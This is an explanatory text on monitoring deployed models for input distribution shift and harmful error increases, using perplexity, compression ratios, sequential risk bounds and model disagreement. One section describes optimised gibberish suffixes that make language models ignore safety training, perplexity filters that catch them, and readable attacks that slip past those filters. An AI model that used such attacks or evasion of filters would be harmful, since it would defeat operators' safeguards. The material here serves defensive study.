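The total is 24 bits for six tokens, so the perplexity is 16. The sentence is 26 bytes long, including spaces, so the total comes to 0.92 bits per byte.

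If an okapi replaces the deer, and the model splits this rarer word into two tokens that take 13 and 5 bits, the sentence takes 33 bits. That is 32% more per byte but only 18% more per token, because the total is divided by one more token. Different models split text differently, so their perplexities aren't directly comparable. An operator who replaces the reference model should compare the old and new scores in bits per byte.

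### What moves perplexity besides foreign content

A rare name adds bits even if the prompt is about a familiar subject. Code, web addresses and mathematics also tend to have high perplexity, and *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a report on Google's language model, warns that a perplexity filter may flag them by mistake. Text in languages that are rare in the training data usually takes more bits too. Neither tokens nor bytes are a neutral unit for comparing languages, because models often split words in less common languages into more tokens, and a Cyrillic letter takes two bytes while an English letter takes one.

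Short prompts are a problem because the model has little context for the first few tokens and because an average over few tokens varies more. Suppose that the code lengths of single tokens are independent and have a standard deviation of 4 bits. Their average then has a standard deviation of about 0.2 bits over 500 tokens, but about 1.8 bits over five. If these averages are normally distributed around the same mean, an alarm set 2 bits above the mean goes off for about 13% of five-token prompts and practically never for 500-token prompts.

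Repetition and boilerplate lower perplexity. Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, generated 200,000 texts with GPT-2 and inspected those with the lowest perplexity. Some were standard documents such as the MIT software licence, and many others repeated one phrase over and over. After a few repetitions, the model predicts the next one with almost complete certainty, much as an image model predicts the next pixel of a plain background. If a faulty program started sending a service prompts that repeated the same sentence many times, the average perplexity could therefore fall.

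An operator who used total code length instead of the average per token would mostly measure prompt length. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) compared total code length with perplexity, using IMDB film reviews as normal data and the much shorter review sentences of SST-2 as foreign data. The AUROC was close to zero with total code length and 0.969 with perplexity.

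### Changes of style and changes of topic

Arora and colleagues also compared how well perplexity detects semantic shift and background shift, their term for a change of style or setting that leaves the classes the same. For example, a background shift occurs when a model that judges whether film reviews are positive receives reviews of restaurants. They fitted a small GPT-2 to each normal dataset and used its perplexity as the score. For comparison, they used the highest class probability from a classifier of similar size. The table gives some of the AUROCs:

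| Normal texts | Foreign texts | Kind of shift | Perplexity | Classifier confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | Background | 0.987 | 0.575 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | Business reviews (Yelp) | Background | 0.779 | 0.671 |
| Five news topics | 36 other news topics | Semantic | 0.602 | 0.789 |
| Four Wikipedia categories | Ten other categories | Semantic | 0.754 | 0.888 |

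Perplexity was better on 11 of the 12 background shifts and worse on both semantic ones. It adds up the bits for every word. A change of style affects most of the words in a news item, whereas only a few of them indicate its topic. Some of the shifts perplexity detected were harmless. The classifier trained on SST-2 was slightly more accurate on the business reviews (94.4%) than on the kind of text it was trained on (93.8%).

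As with photographs and house numbers, the results depended on which dataset was treated as normal. A model fitted to fiction detected text from the magazine *Slate* with an AUROC of 0.816, but a model fitted to *Slate* detected fiction with an AUROC of only 0.606. Government documents and travel guides showed the same asymmetry. The complexity effect would produce this pattern if magazine text takes more bits to encode than fiction, but a wider range of subjects in the magazine might also produce it.

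Repetition reversed the ranking. In one test, the normal inputs were pairs of sentences, and the foreign ones were similar pairs with "and true is true" appended five times to one sentence. The AUROC was 0.196. It was only 0.045 for pairs in which the second sentence repeated most of the first but contained an antonym. A simple word-count classifier trained on examples of both kinds reached 1.000 and 0.973 on these two tests, so the texts were easy to tell apart. Randomly misspelling a word should add bits, but it gave an AUROC of 0.439, which Arora and colleagues do not explain.

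GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. These experiments reveal weaknesses of the score, but the exact figures may not apply to a modern model.

### Perplexity of the output

For models that summarise or translate, monitoring can also use the perplexity of the output. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, tested whether this perplexity reveals inputs that differ from the training data. They trained a summariser on BBC articles and gave it other texts. The AUROC was between 0.800 and 0.909 for forum posts and dialogues, but 0.424 for articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. For an English–French translator, it ranged from 0.343 for texts about information technology to 0.657 for the Koran.

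One common failure suggests how inputs unlike the training data can lead to low perplexity. Given a CNN article, the summariser sometimes wrote only that all images are copyrighted. Such a stock sentence is presumably easy for the model to predict, so its perplexity would be low even though the summary is useless.

A detector based on the model's internal representations did much better. It measured each input's distance from the training texts and subtracted its distance from a broad collection of web text. This is the same idea as subtracting a background model's code length. On the summariser's inputs, the AUROC was 0.828 for CNN and *Daily Mail* articles and at least 0.930 for the other four sources. Without the subtraction, the AUROC for CNN and *Daily Mail* articles was 0.651.

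Ren and colleagues also found that output perplexity predicted summary quality less well on inputs unlike the training data. The rank correlation between perplexity and human ratings was 0.256 on BBC articles but 0.068 on one set of dialogues. Their experiments didn't measure input perplexity, so they are only indirect evidence about monitors that use it.

### Filters for machine-made prompts

Security researchers use input perplexity more narrowly, to detect certain attacks. Some attackers use an optimisation program to find a string of tokens that, when included in a prompt, makes a model ignore its safety training. These strings often look like gibberish and have very high perplexity.

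In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain and colleagues (2023) tested a filter that rejects any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. They also tested a version that checks ten tokens at a time, because an average over the whole prompt can hide a short, improbable string. For example, if 20 tokens in a 500-token prompt carry 14 bits each and the rest average 4 bits, the overall average is only 4.4 bits.

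Both versions caught nearly all the machine-generated strings in the main test, but they also rejected some ordinary instructions from a public dataset. Averaged across five models, the version without windows wrongly rejected 6.3% of these prompts, and the version with ten-token windows rejected 8.9%. The windowed version's rate ranged from 2.5% to 16.2% depending on the model. Jain and colleagues call this many false rejections untenable for a filter that discards prompts, but suggest using perplexity to select prompts for further checks.

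Many of these false alarms probably come from how the threshold was chosen. It was the highest perplexity in a collection of harmful requests without any added strings, so the filter could not reject those requests, but the ordinary instructions are a different kind of text. An operator who sets a threshold on one kind of prompt and then receives more varied ones can also expect many false alarms.

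The Gemini report found that perplexity filtering worked extremely well against unreadable strings but poorly against attacks written in readable language. It also notes that the filter may add no computation, because the model calculates the token probabilities anyway. A stream monitor could use the same score, but a few attacks among thousands of prompts would barely change the average, so the monitor would detect attacks only if they became common.

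### Dividing by the compressed size

Carlini and colleagues searched for passages that GPT-2 had memorised from its training data, but repetitive texts also ranked at the top of their list. To remove them, they divided the logarithm of each text's perplexity by its compressed size under zlib, which uses the same DEFLATE method as PNG and gzip. Repetition makes both numbers small, so its effect on the ratio largely cancels out. A memorised passage has a low ratio because GPT-2 predicts it well but zlib can't compress it much.

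They checked 100 high-ranking candidates for each way of generating texts. Among texts that GPT-2 started from scratch, 9 of the 100 candidates chosen by perplexity were memorised, compared with 59 of those chosen by the ratio. Among texts that began with a few words from a web page, the numbers were 39 and 67. In a plot of the texts started from scratch, most of those with a low perplexity also had a small compressed size, which shows the complexity effect. All the texts were 256 tokens long, so their length in tokens can't explain this.

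The ratio corrects for complexity, as subtracting the PNG size does for images, but it makes a different assumption about the compressor. Instead of wasting the same number of bits on every kind of input, the compressor has to use the same multiple c of the entropy. Dividing the mean code length under the model by the mean compressed size then gives

(1/c) · (1 + KL/H)

where H is the entropy of the inputs and KL their divergence from the model. The ratio is 1/c when there is no divergence, however complex the inputs are. In the following example, with invented numbers in bits per byte, a higher score means a more foreign prompt:

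| Prompts | Model | zlib | Model minus zlib | Model divided by zlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 1.0 | 4.0 | −3.0 | 0.25 |
| Familiar program code | 1.5 | 6.0 | −4.5 | 0.25 |
| Repetitive foreign messages | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.40 |
| Dense foreign text | 2.4 | 6.0 | −3.6 | 0.40 |
| Pasted software licences | 0.1 | 4.0 | −3.9 | 0.03 |

The model's code length alone makes the repetitive messages look more normal than the questions and makes familiar code look foreign. Subtracting zlib's code length corrects both errors, but it makes the dense foreign text look more normal than the questions, because zlib wastes more bits on dense text. Dividing by zlib's code length ranks both foreign streams as less normal than the familiar ones.

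None of the scores would trigger an alarm if users suddenly began pasting software licences, unless the operator also set a lower limit. Zlib detects repetition within a prompt, but not that a licence is a common document. Carlini and colleagues similarly found that the ratio often picked out licences and news headlines.

Perplexity is an average per token, while the compressed size is a total, so the original formula would give longer prompts lower scores. An operator should instead divide the model's total code length for the prompt by the compressed size. Very short prompts remain a problem because zlib adds several bytes to every file and finds few repeats in a short text. For example, zlib makes the sentence about the deer longer.

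*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) used the same ratio, again to separate memorised text from the rest of a model's output. Neither study tested the ratio on a stream of inputs, so their results don't show how well it would work in a monitor. A direct test could start with the sentence pairs that contain repeated phrases, where perplexity alone fails and the zlib correction should help most.

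### Shift in real user prompts

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) provide a larger and more realistic test of perplexity. Their framework, LENS, uses WildChat, a collection of prompts that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. They kept 479,000 English prompts and formed 192 pairs of training and test sets. In 64 pairs, the test prompts were more recent than the training prompts. In 56, the test prompts came from a different group of users, defined by how early they joined and how many prompts they sent per day. In the other 72, the test prompts came from a different city or region.

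They measured the shift in each pair in four ways:

- MAUVE compares how the two sets of prompts are distributed across the model's internal representations.
- The Δ-score is the probability that a random test prompt is more typical of the training set than a random training prompt is.
- BLEU measures how many short word sequences the two sets share.
- Perplexity measures how well a language model fitted to the training prompts predicts the test prompts.

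To measure lost performance, Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned three language models on each of 27 training sets, which gave 81 models. They compared each one with an "oracle", the same base model fine-tuned on data that included prompts from the test set's own source. GPT-4o judged which model gave the better answer, and the loss rate is the share of comparisons that the oracle won. For the first three measures, a lower value means a larger shift, while for perplexity a higher value does.

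| Training and test prompts | MAUVE | Δ-score | BLEU | Perplexity | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random samples | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.0086 | not reported |
| Earlier and later | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.0100 | 44% |
| Different user groups | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.0075 | 87% |
| Different places | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.0186 | 88% |

Perplexity predicted performance poorly. It was slightly lower for different user groups than for random samples, yet the models performed worse on those groups in 87% of the comparisons. The published values can't be ordinary perplexities, which are never below 1, and Seegmiller and Preum don't explain the scale.

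The other measures detected all three kinds of shift but didn't rank them by their effect either. All four measures showed a larger shift over time than between user groups, although the loss rate over time was only half as high. Within a single kind of shift, the measured shift was more closely related to the loss rate. As the gap between training and test months grew, MAUVE fell and the loss rate tended to rise. Prompts from California and Tokyo were unusually similar, with a MAUVE of 0.54, and their loss rate was 77%, compared with an average of 88% for different places. Seegmiller and Preum don't report each measure's correlation with the loss rate, so we can't rank the four precisely.

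The gap between the loss rates of 44% and 87% may come partly from differences in the oracles' training data. In the comparison over time, the oracle trained on all months up to the test month, so the two models had seen many similar prompts. In the other comparisons, the oracle trained only on data from the test group or place. There is also no loss rate for models trained on random samples, which would show how often an oracle wins when nothing has shifted.

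Seegmiller and Preum suspect that perplexity did poorly because the language models were pre-trained on so much text that few prompts had high perplexity. In that case, a prompt's score depends mainly on how predictable it is to any good model. An operator could correct for this by using the model before fine-tuning as a background model and subtracting its code length from the fine-tuned model's. The difference would reflect what the model learned from the normal prompts, but LENS does not test this correction.

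The prompts also differed in ways that affect perplexity directly. In a small manual sample, heavy users often sent near-identical prompts based on a template, which should lower perplexity, while later prompts were longer and had more formatting instructions. Perplexity was highest between prompts from different places, perhaps because of dialect, as Seegmiller and Preum suggest. Language may also have contributed, since one of their example prompts from Paris is in French, although they selected only prompts classified as English.

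### Prompts that depend on earlier prompts

A monitor can feed bits per byte into any of the change-point rules described earlier, but conversations violate the independence these rules usually assume. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026), a position paper without experiments, discusses this problem. Users react to earlier answers, tools add their own output, and the documents a system retrieves change over time. Xie treats each prompt, its response and any later feedback as one step in a continuing process, and proposes applying a change-point rule to a score from each step.

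Scores for prompts from the same user can be correlated, and ignoring this can cause many false alarms. Suppose that each user sends 20 prompts in a row and that any two scores from the same user have a correlation of 0.3. The average over a window of 200 prompts then varies as much as an average over only 30 independent ones. An operator who assumes independence and sets the threshold three standard deviations above the mean would expect a false alarm in about one of every 740 windows, but the actual rate is about one in eight.

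Xie suggests looking for a change in the distribution of the next score given the history, instead of in the scores taken alone. For perplexity, this could mean scoring each prompt with the earlier conversation as context. If a user pastes the same unusual error log into ten prompts, the log then takes many bits to encode only the first time. Some dependence between scores would remain, because someone who writes unusual prompts will probably write more of them. As with the pictures, the operator should still set the threshold on normal data in their original order, which here means complete conversations.

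The system around the model can change as well. If an update adds a long standard instruction to every prompt, perplexity may fall even though users are asking the same questions. Operators can avoid this by scoring only the user's words. Xie also warns that guarantees calibrated before such a change may no longer hold, in which case the operator has to suspend them and recalibrate the monitor.

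## Whether an alarm means the model is failing

Neither subtracting complexity from the score nor using a better change-point rule prevents harmless-shift alarms (real changes in the inputs that leave the model working as well as before), because both use only the inputs. The model's error rate depends on something else as well:

error rate = Σ q(x) · e(x)

Here q(x) is the probability of input x in the current stream, and e(x) is the probability that the model's answer to x is wrong. Code lengths can reveal a change in q but contain no information about e.

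Suppose the share of night pictures at the forest camera rises from 30% to 60%. If the classifier is wrong on 8% of pictures both by day and by night, its error rate stays at 8%. If it is wrong on 5% by day and 15% by night, its error rate rises from 8% to 11%. The code lengths change identically in both cases, so no rule that uses only code lengths can distinguish them.

The error rate can also rise while q stays the same, as with the loan applicants who begin to default more often. Suppose muntjac, a small deer, appear in 15% of the pictures, and the ecologists decide to record them separately from other deer. The classifier still outputs "deer" for them, so its accuracy falls by up to 15 percentage points, but the code lengths don't change.

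The runway experiment by Dario and colleagues shows that unusual inputs can be only weakly linked to errors. The runway detector made an error on 20.2% of ordinary test images, meaning those without artificial fog or blur. The input monitor, which checked simple properties such as brightness, flagged 19.1% of these images, and the detector was wrong on 21% of the flagged ones, so a flag barely changed the chance of an error. A second monitor checked whether values inside the network stayed within the ranges seen during correct detections. It caught almost as many errors with about half as many flags, and the detector was wrong on 38% of the images this monitor flagged.

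### An early attempt to measure harm

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2019) compared many ways to detect a shift and then tried to judge whether the shift was harmful. Most detectors reduced each image to a few numbers, using methods such as principal components, random projections, autoencoders or the class probabilities from the classifier already in use, and then tested statistically whether these numbers differed between new and normal images. Another detector trained a new network, called a domain classifier, to distinguish new images from normal ones, and reported a shift if the network did better than chance on images it had not seen.

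They applied ten kinds of shift to handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, including noise, rotation, adversarial changes and the removal of images from one class. Most shifts affected 10%, 50% or all of the images. They set every test to a false-alarm rate of 5%. The table shows how often three of the detectors found the shift:

| New images tested | Raw pixel values | Class probabilities | Domain classifier |
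|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 19% | 1% |
| 100 | 36% | 47% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 70% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 72% | 79% | 67% |

The detector that used class probabilities worked best on average, and an operator with a classifier already has these probabilities. But its detection rate varied widely between shifts. With 10,000 images, it detected the strongest noise every time but the weakest noise only 10% of the time.

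Some of the shifts that Rabanser and colleagues detected were harmless. In one experiment, they used COIL-100, a collection of images showing 100 objects from all sides, with views from one half of the circle as normal data and views from the other half as new data. The tests detected a clear shift, but the classifier remained about as accurate as before. The tests even detected a shift between the official training and test images of MNIST, which researchers usually treat as samples from the same distribution. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. A test on the sixes alone gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it did not harm the classifier. With enough data, a sensitive test will find some difference between almost any two collections.

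To judge whether a shift was harmful, Rabanser and colleagues took the images that the domain classifier rated most likely to be new, obtained their correct labels, and measured the deployed model's accuracy on them. They considered the shift harmful if accuracy was low. They report that this required labels for 0.1% to 1% of the images in the sample.

This procedure measures accuracy on the most unusual inputs, which can be much lower than accuracy on the whole stream. If a model is right on 60% of shifted inputs and 95% of the rest, and a tenth of the stream has shifted, its overall accuracy is still 91.5%, so an operator would need to know both figures. The procedure also checks for harm only where the inputs look different, so it would miss the muntjac error. None of these detectors used code lengths, but a test that did would have the same limits.

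### Tracking the error rate with sequential bounds

An operator who has labels can monitor errors directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that a warning system should ignore harmless shifts and allow continuous monitoring without increasing false alarms. Their method tracks the model's risk, which is its average loss. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate.

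The program compares two bounds:

1. Before deployment, it computes an upper bound U on the normal risk from labelled normal data.
2. After each new labelled input, it updates a lower bound L on the average risk since deployment began.
3. It raises an alarm when L exceeds U plus a tolerance that the operator has chosen.

For example, suppose the classifier is wrong on 10% of 1,000 labelled normal pictures. A standard formula for U adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to this error rate, where n is the number of labels and δ is the accepted probability that the bound is wrong. With δ = 0.05, this adds 3.9 percentage points, so U is 13.9%. If the operator tolerates an increase of 5 points, the alarm goes off when L exceeds 18.9%.

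L has to be valid at all times simultaneously. An ordinary 95% confidence bound has a 5% chance of being wrong at each check, so someone who checks it every day will eventually get a false alarm. A time-uniform bound is wider, but the probability that it is ever wrong stays below a chosen limit. The probability that the monitor ever raises a false alarm is then at most this limit plus δ.

The method requires a loss with a known maximum and a steady supply of labelled inputs that represent the stream. It needs no assumption about how the inputs or the correct labels change, so it can detect the muntjac error as well as the effect of more night pictures. But because L covers the whole period since deployment, a long normal period delays the alarm. If the error rate jumps from 10% to 30% after 1,000 labelled pictures, the average since deployment passes 15% after another 333, or after another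 3,333 if the jump comes after 10,000. The alarm comes later still because L is below the average.

In *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) instead treat the problem as change-point detection. They look for when the expected loss rises, and show that the expected detection delay depends inversely on the size of the rise. A shift that greatly increases the loss therefore triggers an alarm sooner than one that barely changes it, no matter how different the inputs look. Their method also needs labels to compute the loss on each input.

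### Correcting machine-made labels

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* reduces the number of correct labels needed to estimate a deployed model's error rate by having another model label a larger set of inputs. Suppose the deployed model's error rate on a larger set of pictures is 8% when measured against these machine-made labels. On a small set that also has correct labels, the machine-made labels give an error rate of 7%, but the real rate is 12%. Adding this 5-point difference to the 8% gives a corrected estimate of 13%.

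The estimate is right on average even if the machine-made labels are poor. It varies less than an estimate from the correct labels alone if the two kinds of label tend to agree about which answers are wrong. The program can adjust how much weight it gives the machine-made labels, as long as it uses only past data. The false-alarm guarantee, which the paper describes as assumption-free, holds for any labelling model and any type of shift, but it requires the inputs with correct labels to be a random sample of the stream. For example, a bank does not have such a sample if it learns the truth only about payments it chose to investigate.

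In the experiments, each time step provided one input with a correct label and 15 without. A small classifier received CIFAR-10 images with increasing noise, while a larger network supplied the machine-made labels. The average risk exceeded the permitted level at step 600. The prediction-powered monitor raised its alarm at about step 760, compared with step 800 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, which used only the correct labels. A monitor that used no correct labels raised no alarm during the test.

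In another test, a small language model answered questions that became harder from step 200. Its average risk passed the limit at step 280. The alarms came at about step 500 with machine-made labels and about step 530 without them. Better labelling models led to earlier alarms, at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1.

Fifteen extra inputs per step shortened the delay by only 12% to 20% in the two main comparisons. One reason is that a corrected estimate can fall below 0 or above 1, so the program has to rescale it before computing the bound, which makes the bound looser. The machine-made labels speed up detection only if they reduce the variation enough to outweigh this loosening. They also require more computation, because the labelling model has to process all 16 inputs at every step.

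Most experiments also set a high limit on false alarms, allowing a probability of up to 25% that the monitor would ever raise one. In a separate test without a harmful shift, the false-alarm rate stayed below its limit of 15% throughout. An operator who wanted a limit of 1% would have to wait longer for a real alarm than these figures suggest.

### Disagreement between plausible models

When labels are unavailable or arrive too late, a monitor can use the deployed model's uncertainty. D3M, a method by Nguyen and colleagues, checks how much other plausible models would disagree with the deployed one. If several models fit the training data equally well but give different answers to the new inputs, the training data did not determine the right answers for those inputs, and the deployed model may well be wrong.

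Training many complete models would be slow, so D3M replaces the last layer of one network with a probabilistic version. For each input, this layer produces a distribution of scores for each class instead of a single score:

1. The program draws many sets of answers for a batch of inputs and finds the set that disagrees most often with the deployed model's usual answers.
2. Before deployment, it repeats this on many batches of held-out normal inputs, which gives the normal range of the highest disagreement rate.
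3. After deployment, it raises an alarm if the rate for a new batch is higher than in, say, 90% of the normal batches.

The night pictures would cause no alarm if the plausible models agreed about them, however many bits the pictures took.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts known to reduce accuracy: heart-disease records from different hospitals, a newer set of CIFAR-10-style photographs (CIFAR-10.1), and images of lymph-node tissue from different hospitals. The table shows how often four methods detected each shift from 50 inputs, at an intended false-positive rate of 10%. Detectron is an earlier disagreement method, and the last two columns are general shift detectors.

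| Data | D3M | Detectron | Domain classifier | Relative Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 69% | 82% | 98% | 66% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 74% | 83% | 4% | 4% |
| Lymph-node tissue | 99% | 96% | 59% | 89% |

CIFAR-10.1 differs only subtly from the original photographs, and the two general detectors flagged it less often than their permitted false-positive rate. The disagreement methods flagged it in most runs. This is some evidence that disagreement reveals harm that general shift tests miss, but the heart-disease result is evidence against this. D3M's result there varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points over ten training runs.

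In the hospital test case, which concerns deaths within 14 days, the researchers trained the model on data from before 2018 and tested it on later half-year periods. Its performance hardly changed, so alarms were false positives, and D3M had a low rate of these compared with the other detectors. When they trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested on increasing shares of other age groups, performance clearly fell. D3M and all the other methods detected that shift, so D3M's advantage in this case was that it raised fewer alarms about harmless shifts.

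Each D3M check takes little compute because it needs only a pass through the network and some random draws from the last layer. Detectron needs the original training data and retrains a model at each check. However, D3M requires the deployed model to have the probabilistic last layer, and it needs careful tuning. One setting controls how varied the sampled answers are, and if it is too high, every batch triggers an alarm. Even at the intended false alarm rate of 10%, a monitor that checks separate batches of 50 raises a false alarm every 500 inputs on average when nothing has changed, or every five days at the forest camera.

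The theoretical guarantees cover an idealised version of D3M and assume that the correct label for a given input does not change. Like a code-length monitor, D3M cannot detect the muntjac error, because every plausible model learned the old labels. Nguyen and colleagues also prove that D3M can miss a harmful shift no matter how many inputs it receives. This can happen when the deployed model is poorly trained, because many other models then fit the training data about as well but disagree with the deployed model even on normal inputs. Disagreement on the new inputs therefore does not stand out.

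### Why most flags on rare inputs are false

Before asking whether a flagged input caused an error, an operator has to consider how often flagged inputs are foreign at all. Suppose a monitor receives a million inputs, of which one in a thousand is foreign. It catches 80% of the foreign inputs and has a false-positive rate of 1%:

| | Inputs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign | 1,000 | 800 |
| Normal | 999,000 | 9,990 |
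| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,790 |

Only about 7% of the flagged inputs are actually foreign, even though the detector sounds accurate. For half of them to be foreign, without the detector missing more foreign inputs, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.08%.

The share of flags that reveal a model error is a different figure. Suppose the model is wrong on half of the foreign inputs and 5% of the normal ones, and that flags are unrelated to errors within each group. The flagged inputs include about 900 errors, of which 500 are on normal inputs. The model makes about 50,450 errors in total, so checking every flag would find less than 2% of them. This is because most of the model's errors are on normal inputs, which an input monitor is designed to let through.

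A lasting shift is easier to confirm when it affects many inputs. If every input became foreign, the flag rate would jump from 1% to 80%, and a CUSUM with a guaranteed run length of a million inputs would raise an alarm after about five. Accumulating flags hardly helps if only one input in a thousand permanently becomes foreign, because the flag rate then rises only from 1% to 1.08% and the same CUSUM needs about 450,000 inputs to raise an alarm.

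The base rate matters for stream alarms as well. The forest camera takes 36,500 pictures a year. With an average run length of 10,000, it raises three to four chance alarms a year. If its inputs really shift twice a year, about 35% of all alarms are real. Raising the average run length to 100,000 increases that share to about 85% and delays detection by only a few pictures. Even then, if one of the two shifts is harmless, only about 42% of alarms indicate a failing model. Raising the threshold further cannot improve that figure much, because the harmless shift is a real change in the inputs and would still trigger an alarm.

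### Input alarms as a first stage

The main argument for monitoring only risk is that risk is what the operator cares about. A risk monitor doesn't raise alarms for harmless shifts, including most of the changes in complexity that trigger input monitors, and it can detect a change in the correct labels. Input monitoring adds alarms that somebody has to investigate, and when it raises none, operators may wrongly assume the model is working.

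The main advantage of an input monitor is that it can raise an alarm before labels arrive. The hospital in the earlier example has to wait 14 days for complete labels, while an input monitor could report a broken data feed on the first day. Input checks also work in conditions that disable monitors inside the model. When Dario and colleagues added the strongest noise, the runway detector was wrong on 81.6% of images. Their input monitor rejected every image, but the monitor of internal values caught errors on only 4.7%. They therefore recommend filtering inputs first and using the internal monitor on the rest. On the ordinary test images, the detector made 20.2 errors per 100 images. The combined monitors caught 7.1 of these, more than either monitor alone, but also rejected 20.2 images per 100 on which the detector was right. Adding a check of the aircraft's position and angle raised the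 number of errors caught to 9.7 and the number of unnecessary rejections to 31.1. Dario and colleagues consider so many unnecessary rejections unacceptable for a safety-critical system.

Unnecessary alarms do less damage when they lead to a check instead of a rejection or retraining. The cloud can confirm a device's alarms, and an operator can check them by labelling new pictures. Suppose the classifier is normally wrong on 10% of pictures. After each alarm, the operator labels 100 random new pictures and treats the shift as harmful if at least 16 answers are wrong. If the error rate is still 10%, this happens about 4% of the time. If the error rate has risen to 20%, the check detects the rise about 87% of the time. With an average run length of 100,000, the forest camera has between two and three alarms a year, so these checks need about 240 labels a year. Labelling one picture in 16 all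 year, the proportion in the prediction-powered experiments, would take about 2,280 labels.

Labelling only after alarms would still miss the muntjac error, so the operator also needs some labels when the input monitor raises no alarm. Labelling one picture a day adds 365 labels a year. The operator should choose it at random from all the pictures, because an error rate measured only on flagged ones does not describe the whole stream. If the error rate rose from 10% to 25%, a CUSUM on these labelled answers, with a guaranteed run length of 1,000 days, would take about 75 days to detect the rise. That is slow, but a monitor that uses only code lengths would not detect it at all.
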